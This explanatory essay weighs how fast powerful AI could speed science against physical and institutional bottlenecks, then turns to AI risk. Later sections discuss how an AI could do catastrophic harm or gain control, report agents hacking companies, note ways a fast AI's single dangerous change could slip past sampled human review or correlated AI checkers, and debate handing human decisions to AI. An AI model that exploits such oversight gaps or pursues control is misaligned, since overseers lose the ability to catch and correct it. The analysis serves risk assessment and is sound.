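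Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and institutions also slow things down, and Amodei thinks they have held back useful technologies such as nuclear power. The last limit he lists is physical law, which, for example, sets a minimum amount of energy that a computer must use for each bit it erases.

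Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Only the physical laws are absolute, and he thinks an AI could over time find ways around many of the other limits, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

### One slow step

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

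1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that developing a treatment takes ten years, with eight years of thinking, such as planning and analysis, and two years of experiments. Thinking ten times faster shortens the eight years to 0.8. The project then takes 2.8 years, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the two years of experiments, so the project could never go more than five times faster. If the project had been two years of thinking and eight of experiments, infinitely fast thinking would make it only 1.25 times faster.

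Some critics also expect more from AI than Amodei does. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader complains that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei anticipates this objection in a footnote to his essay, where he says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the other limits will reduce the effect. In the example, going from ten times faster thinking to a hundred times would save less than nine months. That answers the reader only if the experiments stay as they are.

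Slow steps also matter outside the laboratory. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth in American labour productivity. The first estimate was 1.8 percentage points. Allowing for tasks at which Claude failed reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2, and allowing for essential parts of jobs that AI couldn't speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures use data from November 2025, and Anthropic expected later models to fail less often. That by itself wouldn't remove the reduction due to the parts of jobs that AI can't speed up.

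### Shortening the experiments

Amdahl's formula treats the slow part as fixed, but a scientist who understands more may not need the same experiments. Suppose the two years in the example consist of eight three-month experiments, run one after another. If choosing better experiments reduces the number needed to four, they take one year, and with ten times faster thinking the project takes 1.8 years. If the scientist can also run them two at a time, the project takes 1.3 years, nearly eight times faster than at the start. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments set the pace, an AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could manage, and so design a more informative next experiment.

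Amodei's forecast for biology depends on this kind of gain. He expects powerful AI to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets, and many could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

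That evidence is only suggestive. The same people may keep making discoveries because one success brings them money and talented students. The long wait for CRISPR was also mostly a wait for data. Researchers recognised it as a defence against viruses only in 2005, once they could compare its sequences with the genomes of many viruses. Even a cleverer reader in 1990 would not have had those genomes. Better thinking could mainly have shortened the seven years or so between that comparison and gene editing.

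Better understanding could shorten clinical trials too. Amodei says that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average benefit *δ* by the usual statistical standard, a simple trial needs roughly

*n* = 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients in each group, where *σ* measures how much patients vary. A drug whose benefit is a tenth of *σ* needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while one with five times the benefit needs 64. Hospitals can recruit 64 patients much sooner. They can't make any patient's illness run faster, though, and a rare side effect may not show up among so few people.

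Amodei thinks a thousand years of progress in five to ten years might be possible, but is very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one, even though a thousand years in ten would be the same average speed. The difference is waiting time. If every line of research includes five years of unavoidable waiting, but any number of lines can run side by side, a great deal can happen in ten years and hardly anything can finish in one. The wait can be especially long in research on ageing. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years, but admits that nobody might be able to tell by then.

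The disagreement is mainly about how far thinking can replace experiments. In Tadepalli's formula for software progress at AI companies, labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress, almost the same as Amdahl's formula in the first example. But a thousand times the labour gives about 45 times the progress, while Amdahl's formula in that example never gives more than five times. Experience with moderate speed-ups therefore won't show which kind of formula is right for a world with vastly more thinking in it.

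### What the Manhattan Project shows

Mukunda (2026) argues from history in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that brilliance is seldom enough. During the Second World War, the United States gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design an atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Los Alamos accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80 per cent went on plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

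The figures show that a design is useless without the means to carry it out. They don't show that thinking contributed 4 per cent of the result, because a cheap input can still be essential, as a key is to starting a car. They also don't separate thinking from making, since physicists and engineers had to work out how the plants should operate.

Time is a better measure than money here. The physicists had the simpler uranium bomb ready before the plants had delivered enough uranium for it, so faster thinking at Los Alamos would not have saved any time. But in 1944 they discovered that the simple design wouldn't work with plutonium, and inventing a harder one held up the project for a while.

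Better ideas later also cut the cost of separating uranium, the expensive part. The wartime project tried to do this in centrifuges but gave up on them. Engineers made them work after years of building and testing machines, and modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, one of the main wartime methods.

Mukunda also cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He takes this as a sign that intelligence yields less and less. The same number of researchers would indeed achieve far less today. But chips kept improving because the industry could hire more people, and if AI can supply millions of researchers, progress may continue even if each one contributes less.

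### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main delay comes from how people and organisations adopt a technology. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which also meant training workers and managing them differently.

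Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption. A better language model may appear every few months, but a hospital takes years to change how it works. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed.

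*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Still, some readers think the word understates the change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

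A more serious criticism is that people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users is misleading. In a 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours. The gap has surely narrowed since, so this reply needs newer figures.

Another criticism is that AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or schools to adopt anything. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development by September 2026, up from almost nothing in January. A few companies could therefore improve AI very quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, than the two camps' slogans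 suggest. The two sides list what they agree on in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). Both expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029.

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had shifted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They chart people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They say many people who take the potential seriously ignore the obstacles, while those who stress the obstacles often treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take the obstacles seriously and look for ways to change the institutions behind them.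 When someone points out that clinical trials rather than drug discovery will hold medicine back, they ask how to make trials faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

This makes Kapoor and colleagues' practical advice hard to tell apart from some of Amodei's. They link to his essay as an example of ignoring obstacles, which is unfair, since he lists five kinds of obstacle and proposes reforming trials himself. They still disagree about speed. Amodei thinks intelligence will increasingly find ways around institutions, whereas Kapoor and colleagues think people have to change the institutions, and that this will happen only as fast as people change. Neither side can yet point to a field where AI as capable as Amodei describes has been at work for several years.

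### How AI has changed the pace of science so far

Weaker systems already provide some evidence. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing.

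Science can speed up even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight of them. With AI it has twenty ideas and tests ten. Its backlog now grows by ten a month instead of two, although it tests 25 per cent more ideas. Whether the extra ideas help depends on whether anyone can pick out the good ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this choice as the central problem once reasoning becomes plentiful, and notes that human experts chose which biomedical hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist system to test in the laboratory. In TASTE, models were barely better than chance at a similar choice.

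Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that scientists used Claude mostly to analyse data and to write. In an accompanying survey, researchers said having ideas and collecting data mattered most, but they used Claude much less for either. They hardly used it for the tasks it was least suited to, which included most physical work.

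Anthropic's economists estimated that current models could roughly double scientific output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every step that isn't physical could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work keeps the gains lower in biology and chemistry. These are scenarios based on the economists' assumptions, and nobody has measured such gains. If Amdahl's formula applied directly, a ceiling of 16 would mean that physical work made up only about 6 per cent (1/16) of research in statistics and computer science.

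OpenAI's data show a similar pattern of use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All were on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more hopeful than most scientists.

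Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company said in 2021 that it had gone from searching for a target in the body to choosing a candidate drug in about 18 months, which is unusually fast. In 2025 it published encouraging results from a twelve-week trial with 71 patients, and in September 2026 it dosed the first patient in the final stage of testing. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then take about eleven years, and would still have taken more than nine if AI had done its part instantly.

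AI could do more for medicine by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If better understanding raised that to two in ten, companies would need to test half as many drugs for each success, even if every trial took as long as before. Researchers can't tell from one drug whether the success rate is rising.

Robots may also shorten laboratory work. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that in March 2026 the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened its Cloud Lab, where scientists describe an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent tells them what it would cost to run on the company's automated equipment. Parallel Bio is building a "lights-out" laboratory in which robots work around the clock. Operating 168 hours a week instead of 40 could let a laboratory do about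 four times as much routine handling, but it would not speed up a culture that needs ten days to grow.

This had hardly begun to produce results when the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 300 leaders in the spring. Only 1 per cent saw AI delivering value in the wet laboratory, where people handle cells and chemicals, while 54 per cent saw it doing so for regulatory documents. The second figure supports Amodei's view, since paperwork is one of the human constraints he expects AI to get around.

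### Where results can be checked at once

In mathematics and much of software, the slow step almost disappears. OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours because they didn't have to wait for anything outside the computer. Nearly all of the project was thinking, so *p* in Amdahl's formula was close to 1 and faster thinking shortened almost the whole job. Mukunda expects people to use AI first where feedback is quick and clear, and to gain less from it on the problems that remain. So the speed of the mathematical results is a poor guide to how soon AI will cure cancer.

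Even AI research is only partly like mathematics. A program can run in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method works may take weeks on thousands of chips. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does such work and how well it does tasks that can be checked quickly.

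## Would an AI need to understand everything to be dangerous?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no machine could foresee everything, however intelligent it was. Their argument would rule out the kind of dangerous AI common in stories, which foresees even each attempt to stop it. They are answering the idea behind Laplace's demon, that a mind with enough facts could calculate the future. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, and some uncertainty always remains because no instrument is perfectly precise. The best-known example is the weather. After about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less well than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

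### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, works through a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, and they leave in directions that differ by twice as much. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least

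2*L*/*R* × *d* = 5*d*

apart. The same thing happens at every bounce, so an error of *d* grows to at least 5^*N* × *d* after *N* bounces. If the error starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Better measurement helps little. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre allows predictions for about three bounces. A camera a thousand times more precise adds only about four more, since each bounce multiplies the error by about five and 5⁴ is 625. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than the width of an atom, which AI Impacts treats as the limit set by quantum mechanics. That extra precision would add only ten bounces,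 and no real ball or disk is smooth on that scale.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Networks of neurons can also behave chaotically, with errors growing large in under a second. If brains behave this way, an AI couldn't copy someone's brain and try out sentences on the copy until it found one that worked. The piece also dismisses stories in which one carefully chosen remark from an AI changes somebody's tone of voice and sets off a chain of events that ends in disaster.

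### Acting without long forecasts

The argument rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but most plans don't. Fast correction can make up for poor prediction. If someone could nudge the pinball back on course after every bounce, to within a tenth of a millimetre, it would never be more than about half a millimetre off at the next disk, however many times it bounced. Engineers control the turbulent gas in experimental fusion reactors in a similar way, by measuring it and adjusting magnets many times a second.

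That suits a computer, provided it can see and act quickly. An AI attacking a computer network could see the result of each step almost at once. If it needed people to build something, it might have to wait weeks between corrections. This is one reason delays in the physical world matter to safety as well as to progress.

An agent can also avoid the unpredictable parts of a system. AI Impacts concedes that professional pinball players do this. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so they rarely need to predict where it would go after several bounces off the disks.

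An AI in a conflict only needs to do better than its opponents, who face the same limits. People have driven many animal species to extinction without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead. Anyone using the chaos argument to show that people are safe would have to show that people already perform nearly as well as possible at whatever decides the conflict.

In 2022, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. It also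 notes that the Swedish pattern could arise because leaders need other qualities, such as charisma.

Persuasion shows how a limit on prediction differs from a limit on power. A fraudster can't predict what any one person will say next, but can send the same message to a million people and wait for the few who believe it.

### How much would a catastrophe require?

Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. How much an AI would need to understand to do serious harm depends on the kind of harm.

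Lasting control over people would take broad competence. Someone would have to keep power stations running and chip factories supplied, and the AI would have to deal with resistance for years. It could get some of this competence from people it paid or deceived, but it would then have to manage them well. Doing great damage once takes much less. A virus can kill millions without understanding anything, and an AI that couldn't run a restaurant could still do great damage if it was far better than people at one dangerous skill.

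Causing damage is also often easier than preventing it, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and its defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one before an attacker finds it. If the chances are independent, the defenders have only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of fixing them all.

### Where acting is mostly a matter of text

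Software is a nearly ideal field for a language model because programs are text and an AI can quickly test whether a suspected flaw is real. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that since April AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. By 13 November, the number of flaws disclosed during the year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.

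In October, researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that around 70 per cent of websites use. Sabin (2026) ranks this among the most consequential security discoveries AI has made, in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people had raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004, but nobody had made one work. The AI didn't need to understand medicine or politics to find these flaws, or know anything about the people who run the websites.

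Finding a flaw does not in itself cause harm, and in this case the finders reported the flaws so that others could fix them. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google observed attacks on only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is an annualized increase of about two thirds, so attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries. On average, the flaws that Google attributed to AI were more serious than the others, though Google thinks this is largely because people had pointed the AI at sensitive systems.

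The Straits Times reports that autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the summer. In October, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Neither attack was a catastrophe, but both show that AI can do harm in a field where it is strong while remaining weak in many others.

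### Where acting needs hands and materials

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work of a kind that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without a teacher for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

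Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful, even though leading models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests.

One reason may be that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and people who used the models more did no better on the task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Polanyi's view that some knowledge is easier to show than to put into words. But not all the results support that view, since more than half of the people without language models succeeded at growing cells, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

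The trial's results are very uncertain because so few people finished. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting this. So Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all the tasks, and estimated that a model makes someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models may therefore have helped somewhat, or even hindered slightly, but they probably didn't triple the chance of success.

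The participants were also beginners, using models that are now well over a year old. An expert could catch many of the mistakes that misled them, and newer models may make fewer. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, and someone acting alone would have to get past other people to obtain these.

This weakens the contrast with software. The people who found the PHP flaws were professionals with 2026 models, and a fair comparison would give beginners and experts the same models in both fields. Still, an AI can attack a computer through a network connection, while newer models alone won't remove its need for skilled people or automated equipment in biology. Each person or company involved might refuse or raise the alarm.

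### Trusting a system because it knows so much

An AI could also do harm without attacking anyone, through people's trust in it. A doctor can look up a system's answers about preeclampsia and easily see that it knows more than she does, but its judgement about when to deliver a baby is much harder to check. If she assumes its judgement is good because it knows so much, she may let it make the decision it is worst at.

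A good average can hide the problem. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 950 are ordinary cases and 50 are unusual:

| Who decides | Ordinary cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 855 (90 per cent) | 40 (80 per cent) | 895 |
| The AI | 931 (98 per cent) | 25 (50 per cent) | 956 |
| The AI for ordinary cases, the doctor for unusual ones | 931 | 40 | 971 |

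A hospital that compared totals would choose the AI over the doctor and be right on average. But it would get 15 more of the unusual cases wrong, which would make disasters more likely if they mostly come from unusual cases. Giving the AI the ordinary cases and doctors the unusual ones is better still, provided someone can tell which cases are unusual and the doctors stay in practice.

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once an AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical, and they cite self-driving cars as an example.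 Amodei said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide less well than AI would.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei then called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his reply, in which he distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He rejected government by AI, even if it made better decisions, because he thinks people should not give up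 self-determination for efficiency, and he rejected autocracy for the same reason. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

All three men run competing businesses and have an interest in how the public sees them. Amodei is right to separate the question of whether an AI decides better than people from the question of whether people should keep the decision even if it does. The comparison with cars bears only on the first question, and only where somebody can count the results. Crashes per million kilometres are a fair test of driving, but there is no such count for decisions about war or the economy, and an AI's knowledge of history or economics can't substitute for one.

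Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes how people could lose control without deciding to give it up. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people do, even people who have AI to help them. Its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering, because they only slow the business down. If this happened throughout the economy, the market might serve machines as much as people. Ball says the AI industry largely accepts this future because it seems inevitable, not because people think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome.

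Amodei's distinction doesn't fully answer Ball, since a company could hand over one task after another without ever voting to be governed by AI, and end up with few decisions left to make. Competition offers some protection, because a company whose AI has poor judgement should lose money and customers. But if the bad results take ten years to appear, the company that hands over its decisions fastest may drive more careful ones out of business first. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all. His argument concerns much more capable systems, but a company can make Ball's choice as soon as an AI looks better than its managers, whether or not it is.

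### Work that people can't check in time

Even if people keep the final decision, they may no longer be able to check what they are approving. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to oversee it.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes to a program in a week and human reviewers have time to read 100 of them, chosen at random. If one change in a hundred is faulty, the reviewers have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault, so they will soon learn that something is wrong. But if only one of the 10,000 is dangerous, they have a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. This can happen even if the AI understands no more than the reviewers, as long as it works much faster than they do.

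Software security already has a version of this problem. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that one Anthropic model had found. The PHP project relied heavily on volunteers, who had to rush to finish a repair after details leaked. In both cases the flaws the AI found were real, but people struggled to fix them fast enough.

AI research carries a greater risk because mistakes could affect the systems that people use for later checks. Amodei says that researchers may not be able to trust an AI's work on making AI safe, and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times. That figure gives an idea of how much there is to supervise, though it doesn't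 mean the work went unsupervised.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. No individual fully understands medicine today either, but for each part there is someone who understands it, and other people can ask them.

People can also use one AI to check another. If two checkers each independently miss a tenth of the faults, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. But two copies of one model may miss the same faults, and then the second adds nothing. Formal proofs are better where they are possible, since a computer can check every step. Someone still has to specify correctly what the software should do, though, and nobody has a formal specification of good economic policy.

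### Which objections still leave a danger

These dangers depend on the five-step argument to different degrees. Access and absorption matter for all of them, but none requires access to everything or understanding of every subject.

| Danger | What it needs from the later steps | Objections that leave it standing | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Greater skill than the defenders have, in one field | AI has no body; it can't foresee everything; its general judgement is poor | Defenders who find and fix flaws first |
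| Misuse of biology | Useful knowledge in one field, along with people or machines that can carry out the work | AI can't foresee everything; its general judgement is poor | The need for practical skill and materials; people who refuse to help |
| Misplaced trust | Only that people believe the AI understands better than they do | A store of information isn't understanding; judgement can't come from text alone | Track records for the particular kind of decision, including unusual cases |
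| Work that people can't check | Only that the AI is useful enough for people to rely on and faster than they can check | AI understands no more than people do; it lacks experience of the world | Slower use, independent checks and formal proofs |

For attacks on software, it makes no practical difference whether the AI's skill counts as understanding. The objection that experiments and factories are slow also offers little reassurance about these attacks, but it does apply to biology, where the delays give people more time to notice and respond.

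The sceptics' case usually makes AI seem less dangerous, but it makes AI seem more dangerous when people misplace their trust. If an AI can absorb everything on record and still lack understanding or judgement, people who rely on it because of what it knows are in more danger than they would be if it understood.
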